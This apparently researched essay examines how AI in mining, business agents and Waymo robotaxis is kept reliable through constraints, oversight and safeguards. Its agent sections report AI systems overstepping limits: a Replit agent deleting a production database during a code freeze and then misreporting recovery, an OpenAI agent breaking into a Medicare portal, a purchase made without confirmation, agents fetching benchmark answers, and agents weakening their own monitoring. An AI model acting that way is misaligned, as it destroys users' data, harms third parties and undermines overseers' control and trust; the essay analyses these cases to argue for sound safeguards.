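Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) write in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* that an alert, experienced driver might well have recognised such conditions and slowed down. They also point out that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than manual ones.

Rain is foreseeable even in a dry region, and handling it doesn't require general intelligence. The system needed an enforced limit on its operating conditions. A rain gauge or wheel-slip sensor that automatically slowed the trucks would depend less on somebody noticing the wet conditions. The constraint had already failed by the time of this collision, but only equipment was damaged because the cabs were empty and no one else was there.

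### Trucks that moved as workers boarded

An incident in December 2019 was more alarming because there were people beside the trucks. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mines department, describes what happened:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and some light vehicles lost contact with the control system.
2. The system kept a protective "safety bubble" around those vehicles. This made two driverless trucks stop, although they had not lost contact themselves.
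3. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and could not move by themselves. They sent two operators to drive them away manually.
4. Staff also deactivated the light vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one, the safety bubble disappeared.
5. With nothing in their way, the trucks sounded their horns twice and carried on with their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the second truck's path.

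Apart from the trailer, everything worked as designed. The trucks were in "exception mode", which meant they had stopped but could start again. Lights on the trucks showed this, but the operators didn't notice them, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard. DMIRS also found that earlier communications problems might have made the operators less wary.

The trucks' errors normally have minor consequences because people are kept away from the trucks. Recovering a stopped truck puts a person beside it when the network is unreliable and staff may not know what the truck will do. The failed trailer weakened several protections at once, because it stopped the trucks, brought people to them and misled the staff who then removed the safety bubble.

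Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a communications failure. As the operator was returning, the connection came back and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a truck regained its wireless connection and reversed into a parked truck. Neither accident injured anyone.

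Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only if the machine can't start again while somebody is close to it. DMIRS told mines to define when a truck is safe to approach and make that state easy to recognise. Queensland's inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart trucks after a communications failure. Procedures like these depend on people remembering them under pressure. It would be safer if a worker could lock a truck in its stopped state before approaching, so that no network message could move it.

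### How far the successes generalise

Companies have more reason to announce successful trials than failed ones. Suppose 20 plants try an AI controller and five succeed. If all five publish their results but only one of the 15 failures does, a reader will find five successes in six reports, or 83%, when the real success rate was 25%. Nobody knows how many plants have tried something like the ENEOS controller and given up.

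The successful sites were also unusually suitable. ENEOS searched for a process with a clear goal and good data, and Google already had thousands of sensors and skilled engineers. ENEOS Materials has said it would like to use the AI in its polymerisation plant, though it expects this to be difficult. Its 2026 presentation was still about the original column, which doesn't mean other attempts failed. However, four good years on one column are weak evidence about how the AI would perform on a different chemical process.

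Failures are better documented in mining, because Western Australian mines must report certain incidents to the regulator. But when Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked internationally for detailed records of automation incidents, they found them only in Australia. According to HVIA, China had 2,090 autonomous haul trucks by August 2025, more than half of the worldwide total.

The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material. The trucks are clearly useful, but we can't tell from the tonnage how often they slid, stopped or came too close to someone.

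The published cases are good evidence that AI can control industrial equipment for years under tight constraints, and the way it was introduced is a sensible model for other companies. But it is hard to estimate from these cases how likely another company is to succeed. That would require companies to register trials before they start and report all results, including how often the safeguards intervened.

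## AI agents in business and software

The driverless trucks at Jimblebar keep to roads that the mine mapped for them. An AI agent in an office works with databases, websites and email accounts that companies set up for people, and a single login may let the agent read a customer's file, delete it or send it to a stranger. A company that wants an agent to work in a constrained context therefore usually has to build one.

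Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build AI agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Their main results come from the interviews and from 86 survey responses about deployed systems, meaning those in regular use or in a pilot. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance.

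### Short runs and narrow permissions

In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Short runs limit how far errors can build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps about 37% of the time. A person who checks the work after ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds another 90 steps on it.

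The interviews also turned up several ways of limiting what an agent can do:

| Constraint | Example | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed workflow | An insurance agent looks up a patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order | Fewer unfamiliar situations |
| Read-only access | An agent investigates a fault in live software and writes a bug report, but an engineer makes any change | Errors do less harm |
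| Sandbox | An agent works in an isolated test environment, and its changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the live system | More errors caught |
| Restricted tools | An agent has only the permissions of the employee using it | Errors do less harm |
| Internal users first | Employees use an agent before customers do | Errors do less harm, and experts are at hand to catch them |

Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows, in which people chose the steps and the agent could decide how to carry out each one. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

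An agent with read-only access can still leak confidential data, and a leak is irreversible. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams said they currently prioritize quality over security and rely on constraints such as read-only access for most of their security.

Most of the agents also worked slowly enough for people to check them. In 66% of the surveyed systems, users would accept response times of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background.

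Human evaluation was used for 74% of the systems. It is described in the paper's summary as the primary method for those systems, but the survey question let people choose several methods without showing which was the main one. In 52% of systems, a language model judged the output. Every interviewed team that used such a judge combined it with human review. Two of them sent low-confidence cases to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

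People do much of the checking because few business tasks have tests like those programmers run on code. The insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test cases with known answers.

That also makes it hard to change models. One team kept running older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its workflow. The team had developed its prompts and checks around one model's behavior, so a model that was better in general could perform worse in that system until someone reworked them.

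### Who took part in the study

The researchers started with teams in their own professional network and found others from there. They advertised the survey through events, an online course and social media, most of them connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues therefore present the results as qualitative evidence of how developers work, not as fixed estimates for all agents.

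The percentages are also based on few answers, because every question was optional. Sixty people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, a result of 74% would be compatible with a true figure from about 57% to 86%.

A bigger problem is that the study looked for agents that had reached users. Companies whose agents failed may have used the same constraints, and the study has no comparison group of unconstrained agents. It is good evidence that tightly constrained agents can do useful work and that their builders think the constraints are necessary, but much weaker evidence that the constraints caused the agents to succeed. The interviewed teams were also using 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and may let their agents run longer today.

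### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, tested AI agents for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The first draft, released in February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

They divide reliability into four dimensions:

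- **Consistency.** The agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness.** It does as well as usual when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or a user rephrases the request.
- **Predictability.** Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds and is higher for successes than for failures.
- **Safety.** It seldom breaks rules, and any violations do little harm.

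The overall score is the average of the first three.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

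Each agent attempted every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the consistency of the outcome is:

**consistency = (2p − 1)²**

An agent that succeeds four times out of five has *p* = 0.8, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. With three successes the score is 0.04, and with five it is 1.

Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while another completes each task on three out of five attempts. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A company can find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person, but it cannot do this with the second because any task may fail on any attempt.

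An agent that fails every time also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so consistency alone isn't very useful. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency. Three agents that succeeded on 62% to 71% of tasks scored only 0.69 to 0.71.

The first draft's formula for consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Readers spotted the mistake and the team corrected it. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in daily.dev's summary of the draft come from the old formula and aren't comparable with the new ones.

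### Accuracy improved faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where agents have much more freedom.

The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. But on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team has not published results for models released since then.

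Recent models estimate their overall success rate better, but they haven't consistently improved at identifying which tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard had an AUC of 0.54 for separating its successes from its failures, barely better than chance. A less accurate agent, which was right 74.6% of the time, had an AUC of 0.75. For a company that escalates low-confidence cases, the less accurate agent could easily be the better choice, as READY also found with audits of patient records.

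Most agents handled failed tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Rule violations were much rarer in recent models. The most common violation in the customer service tasks was an incorrect charge or refund.

The headline comparison can mislead because the Princeton reliability score deliberately excludes accuracy. An agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 80% has become much more reliable in the ordinary engineering sense, even if its Princeton score stays the same. Most agents also score close to the maximum for handling failed tools and changed formats. Those two tests make up more than a fifth of the overall score, which limits how much it can rise.

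The results for each dimension are more useful than the overall trend. But they come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the safety violations. A company would therefore have to repeat the tests on its own tasks.

### Two deleted databases

When an AI agent has wide permissions, a routine mistake can cause a permanent loss. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the business-software community SaaStr was using an agent made by the coding company Replit when it deleted his production database, which held live data. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

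The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback function had worked.

Afterwards the agent wrote an apology saying it had "panicked". That is poor evidence of what went wrong, since the agent had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable. Its permissions better explain the damage. It was helping to develop software but could also delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to.

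Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing the agent with reworded prohibitions could have revealed the weakness before release. Perhaps so, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Separating the databases protects production data even if nobody knows which wording the agent will ignore.

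Something similar happened in early 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with more than 100,000 learners. He was updating a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026). The agent ran a command that wiped the infrastructure behind the community's course platform, a separate project, as Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

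Grigorev connected the two projects to save money. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he reused part of the course platform's network for the new site, and calls this his first mistake. As a result, an error on the unfinished site could affect a platform that students relied on.

The deletion also removed the database snapshots he had counted on as backups, according to a news report quoted in raouftuniclick's thread on the forum Lemmy. A single command could delete both the database and its snapshots, so the snapshots were not a separate layer of protection. Amazon, which hosted the platform, helped him restore two and a half years of records within about a day.

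Both men got their data back, so the harm was fairly small, but neither could have been sure beforehand that he would. The cases that reach the news can't tell us how often agents delete data, but they do show that a backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it.

### Approval requests

Grigorev had a way to catch the error before it did any damage. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services to match a written description. It normally works in two steps, with a "plan" command that lists the proposed changes and an "apply" command that makes them. Grigorev wrote that he let Claude Code run both commands instead of going through the plan himself. A commenter in dsr12's Hacker News thread (2026) objected that the whole point of having two steps is to check the plan before applying it.

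Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew the course platform so well that he told Rootly, "Wake me up at night, I'll make the change." His familiarity with it probably made the check feel unnecessary. An approval step offers little protection if the person can delegate it to the agent whenever it gets tedious.

Users are more likely to approve requests without reading them carefully when an agent asks often. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 would do serious harm. The user would see a harmful request about once every five working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day, so many users will start clicking "yes" after three seconds, which takes ten minutes a day. The company may still believe that someone is reviewing every request carefully.

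It is better for the agent to ask less often. If 190 of the 200 requests are for actions that can't do lasting harm, such as reading a public page or editing a file in a sandbox, the agent can take them without asking. The user then has ten requests to review each day and can spend three minutes on each in half an hour. If all the harmful requests are among those left for review, one in 50 of the requests the user sees is harmful instead of one in 1,000, which also makes the harmful ones easier to notice. This works only if the permissions are right, because a dangerous action on the "harmless" list would get no review.

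The agent must also be unable to go ahead without asking. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, once made a purchase without the required user confirmation. A payment service that requires confirmation directly from the user would stop such a purchase.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a model's authority to act is separate from its ability to reason, so even a weak model can hold broad credentials. It also explains why narrow tools are easier to control. If an agent calls a function such as "refund order", the service receiving the call can check who is asking, reject an invalid amount and record the request. This is much harder when the agent clicks through a website as a person would.

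### The Medicare breach

Tools can also take an agent far outside its intended context. A Princeton team found a mild example when it audited its own tests. Agents tested on the GAIA benchmark need web access because many of the tasks require research, but in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. The answers were also in a folder the agent could open. The team blocked the sites and removed the answers from the folder.

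In a far more serious case, on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

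The direct damage appears to have been limited. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept any access to the system. But the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

Errors in the agent's research on medical spending seemed low-risk, because somebody could have corrected a wrong figure. The danger came from everything else the agent could do with an internet connection, and the people exposed to that danger had no part in the decision to run the agent.

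A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because the portal publishes Medicare statistics and is the kind of site a researcher should visit. The agent needed limits on what it could do at a site as well as on which sites it could visit. OpenAI could also have given it saved copies of public pages in a sandbox, though this would have made the research less realistic.

Human oversight came much too late. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after looking back over what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. No company could have people watch that many runs, and if even one in 100 million goes badly wrong, a billion runs will include about ten that do. The limits therefore have to work without anyone watching.

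OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and acknowledged that it should have responded better. According to The Straits Times, it also promised to fund better cyber defences and set up a local response task force.

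The breach involved an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it is weak evidence about the agents that businesses buy. But businesses still need to consider how such safeguards could fail. Some agents have weakened their own monitoring.

### Do better models make constraints unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from that level. They expect this gap to remain for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

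The last part of that reply is weak when applied to most businesses. If an agent processes a company's invoices correctly 99.99% of the time, its failures on a new, harder benchmark hardly matter to the company, because the invoices haven't become harder. The argument is stronger if companies respond to each improvement by giving agents harder and more consequential work, as many probably will.

Better models reduce the need for some constraints. A fixed workflow makes sense when an agent often chooses the wrong next step, but it hinders an agent that plans better than the people who wrote it. Human approval also becomes harder to justify as errors become rarer.

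Other constraints, such as backups, remain worthwhile as models improve because they cost little. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a month on a live system, one command in 100,000 destroys the main database, and the company loses $500,000 each time. The expected loss is $50,000 a month. A model that makes a tenth as many of these errors would cut it to $5,000. A daily backup that the agent can't change or delete might reduce the damage from each deletion to $5,000, which would cut the expected loss to $500 a month even with the original model. With both the backup and the better model, it would be $50.

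Constraints can become more important as an agent becomes more capable. A weaker agent on the same task would probably have failed to get into the Medicare portal and gone back to the public figures. An agent's errors are limited partly by what it can do, and that limit disappears as it improves. Better training may make an agent less likely to attempt such things, but a company shouldn't assume that this will come with improvements in research or programming.

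### Longer tasks and slow adoption

Those who expect constraints to disappear soon can point to the growing length of the tasks that agents complete. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains that Kwa and colleagues measured this with the 50% time horizon, which they defined as the time people need for tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success, and found that it had risen rapidly.

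The required success rate matters a great deal. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. If its chance of failing is the same for every minute of human work that a task contains, its other horizons follow:

| Required success rate | Longest task, by human working time |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |
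| 99.9% | about 1 minute 23 seconds |

For the 99.9% horizon to reach 16 hours, all the horizons would have to become nearly 700 times longer, which is between nine and ten doublings. If they doubled every six months, this would take just under five years.

Real agents may not follow this rule, because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which would help them most on long tasks. On the other hand, the benchmark tasks are cleaner than most office work. The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can safely be left alone. It also doesn't measure the harm from a failed task, which may be none or a great deal.

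Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption in high-stakes work depends on the required success rate. With their Princeton colleagues, they distinguish tools that assist a person from systems that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because somebody reviews its work, but may be unacceptable acting alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum standards for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use, as aviation does with certification. According to daily.dev, they argued in the February draft that the gap between capability and reliability helps explain why agents had not yet had the expected economic effect.

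The interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues partly support this. High-stakes industries such as finance, health care and insurance were already using agents by 2025. But the agents that served outside customers usually assisted experts, who made the final check. Organizations adopted agents fairly quickly but were slower to let them act alone. In medicine, experts could keep checking agents' work for years, even if programmers stop reading their agents' code much sooner.

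Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat that asked whether organisations let agents change live systems without human approval if the changes pass automated tests. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this for some changes, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

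A real change of that size in one month would be surprising. The two surveys drew on different self-selected groups of readers and panel members, and August's had only 140 respondents. The fall was even steeper among respondents with the final say over buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August doesn't explain it. The August figures are probably more useful as a rough snapshot than as evidence of a trend.

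In that survey, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already skipped human approval for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. This autonomy is mostly where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it, in low-risk uses. Respondents also had reason to be careful about extending it. Of those who tested agents before release, 61% said that at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers.

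## High-stakes AI without a person checking each decision

Driverless taxis are a hard test of the idea that AI succeeds only when errors have minor consequences, the context is constrained or a person catches the mistakes. A taxi company can't undo a collision the way a company whose AI agent damages a database can often restore a backup, and nobody could approve each movement of the steering wheel in time to prevent a crash. The largest US service is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

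### How the service works

Waymo's cars carry passengers only within set areas of certain cities. By June 2026 they had driven without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. Restricting the service area limits where the cars go and what weather they drive in, but not what other people do on the street.

The software on board Waymo's cars does all the driving. When it is unsure, it can send a question to a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers answer specific questions but don't watch the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* adds that the software resolves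 most of its questions before anyone replies.

Waymo's remote assistance workers are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could make a stopped car move, and only at 2 mph.

If the software can't continue, the car stops and waits for an answer, or for someone to collect it. Brooks points out that Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

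Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride got less than two minutes of remote attention on average, even if the workers were never idle.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. Up to June 2026, it covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

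| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, even though three is a small number. If the true rate were high enough to produce nine such crashes on average, the reduction would still be about 85%.

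The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, about half the 169 that human drivers would have had. In many of those 88, a human driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

The human figures are estimates, which Waymo's researchers built in several steps:

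1. They took police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo used, leaving out freeways.
3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, they added an allowance for the 32% that people never report to the police.

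Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall only from 82% to 74%. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes in this way, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

Location matters much more. Waymo reports an injury rate 71% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 90% lower in San Francisco. The reductions differ mostly because the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate is similar in both cities (0.56 and 0.67).

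An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found the opposite pattern. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The two comparisons cover different miles and may count different crashes, so neither refutes the other. Both show that Waymo crashes less often, but the size of its advantage in any one city is uncertain. The journalist Justin Hughes objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort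 through than data on human drivers.

The average human driver is also not a very demanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo's comparison shows the effect of replacing typical driving, but not whether its cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

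Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Crash rates also don't measure dangerous driving that happened not to cause a crash.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing.

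NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes the fault to two parts of the software that were each meant to improve the driving and caused the problem only in combination. One was a long-standing feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users would do, introduced in a version dated 20 August. With both in place, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way.

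Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and finished correcting the software on all affected cars on 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations. Nobody was hurt, and the crash comparison would not include any of these cases.

The problem continued after the fix. In January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

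Human oversight caused this error. The car had already stopped and would probably have stayed there without the remote worker's answer. The companies that run driverless cars told Senator Ed Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers, but his office says this case casts doubt on that claim. Five human drivers at the scene made the same mistake and passed the bus.

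Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The query will examine whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fix was therefore incomplete, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

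### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is the legal rule, but it sometimes also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo added this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check worked in smaller power cuts.

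In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- **About noon.** Some signals fail. For several hours Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems.
- **About 3 pm.** Waymo begins calling some cars back because its own depots have lost power.
- **About 5 pm.** Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. Some cars wait at dark intersections and add to the congestion.
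- **About 5.55 pm.** Waymo suspends the service and tells its cars to park or return.
- **The next day.** Service resumes, except where the power is still off.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But between noon and 11 pm they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to collect the remaining cars.

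Some accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area during those hours. Many of them must have stopped more than once.

The stopped cars also got in the way of the emergency services. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the power cut. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo's executives instead and got through almost immediately.

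Waiting is a cautious response when a driverless car reaches a traffic light that is out, and one waiting car does little harm. Several on the same street can block it, so the harm from each stop depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby. Stopping was an easier fallback for the driverless trucks at Jimblebar, because a mine can close a road when trucks stop on it.

### Why the remote workers fell behind

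A staff that is more than large enough on a normal day can be far too small when every car needs help for the same reason. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every four hours, or about 3.3 requests a minute in total, and a worker takes a minute to answer each one. If the requests are independent and ten workers are on duty, all ten will be busy at once less than 1% of the time.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request after every 12 minutes of driving. The 800 cars would need 67 answers a minute, but ten workers can give only ten. Each car would get an answer once every 80 minutes on average, so it would drive for 12 minutes and then wait for 68. About 680 of the 800 cars would be stopped at any moment.

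| Response | Average wait per request | Cars waiting at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 workers | 68 minutes | 680 |
| 20 workers | 28 minutes | 560 |
| 40 workers | 8 minutes | 320 |
| 10 workers, 90% fewer requests | Usually seconds | About 7, mostly while getting an answer |

Doubling the staff helps very little compared with cutting the number of requests. The real figures are unknown, and the queue may have been worse than simple arithmetic suggests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspects that the industry has poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first. Photographs showed Waymos blocking other Waymos, so answering requests in order of arrival might help a car that another Waymo was still blocking. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the episode an "operational management failure", as quoted in Mexico Business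 News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert now. An earlier alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers.

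Brooks describes the confirmation check as a leftover debugging feature that Waymo appears to be removing. Whether removing it is a good idea depends on how often the remote workers had been preventing mistakes. If they almost always confirmed what the software was about to do, the checks added delay and little safety. If they often told a car to wait, Waymo will need other evidence that its cars can manage alone. Waymo's filing gives no figure for how often they did this.

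A worse emergency could cut the connection altogether, and Smith points out that cars without a wireless signal could get no remote help. Brooks asks what will happen in the next big earthquake, when the helpers may have to look after themselves. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. If the phones work, that should help a firefighter who finds a car in the way.

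### Is a person still in the loop?

Brooks takes the power cut as evidence that Waymo's cars "need a lot of human help to operate as they do". Waymo told Michael Hiltzik, for his column *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, that it calls the cars fully autonomous because the onboard software always controls them. Both claims can be true. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes says the use of remote helpers was never a secret and isn't very interesting.

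Brooks's reading is hard to contradict, though, because it defines the person in the loop so loosely that it would count even the people who close doors and plug in the cars. It can attribute any success of the service to these helpers and any failure to a shortage of them. Brooks's annual scorecard makes this worse with a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but in fact rely on people whom the companies don't disclose. The category is a fair warning against staged demonstrations, but it also lets him avoid counting a prediction as wrong.

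A measurable version of the claim would include, for each kind of situation, how often people intervene, how quickly they must do so, and what happens if they don't.

| Situation | How often people help | Time available | If nobody helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pedestrian steps into the road | Never | A second or two | The software must avoid the collision alone |
| A traffic signal is dark | Occasionally, but in bursts | A minute or two before traffic backs up | The car waits and may block the street |
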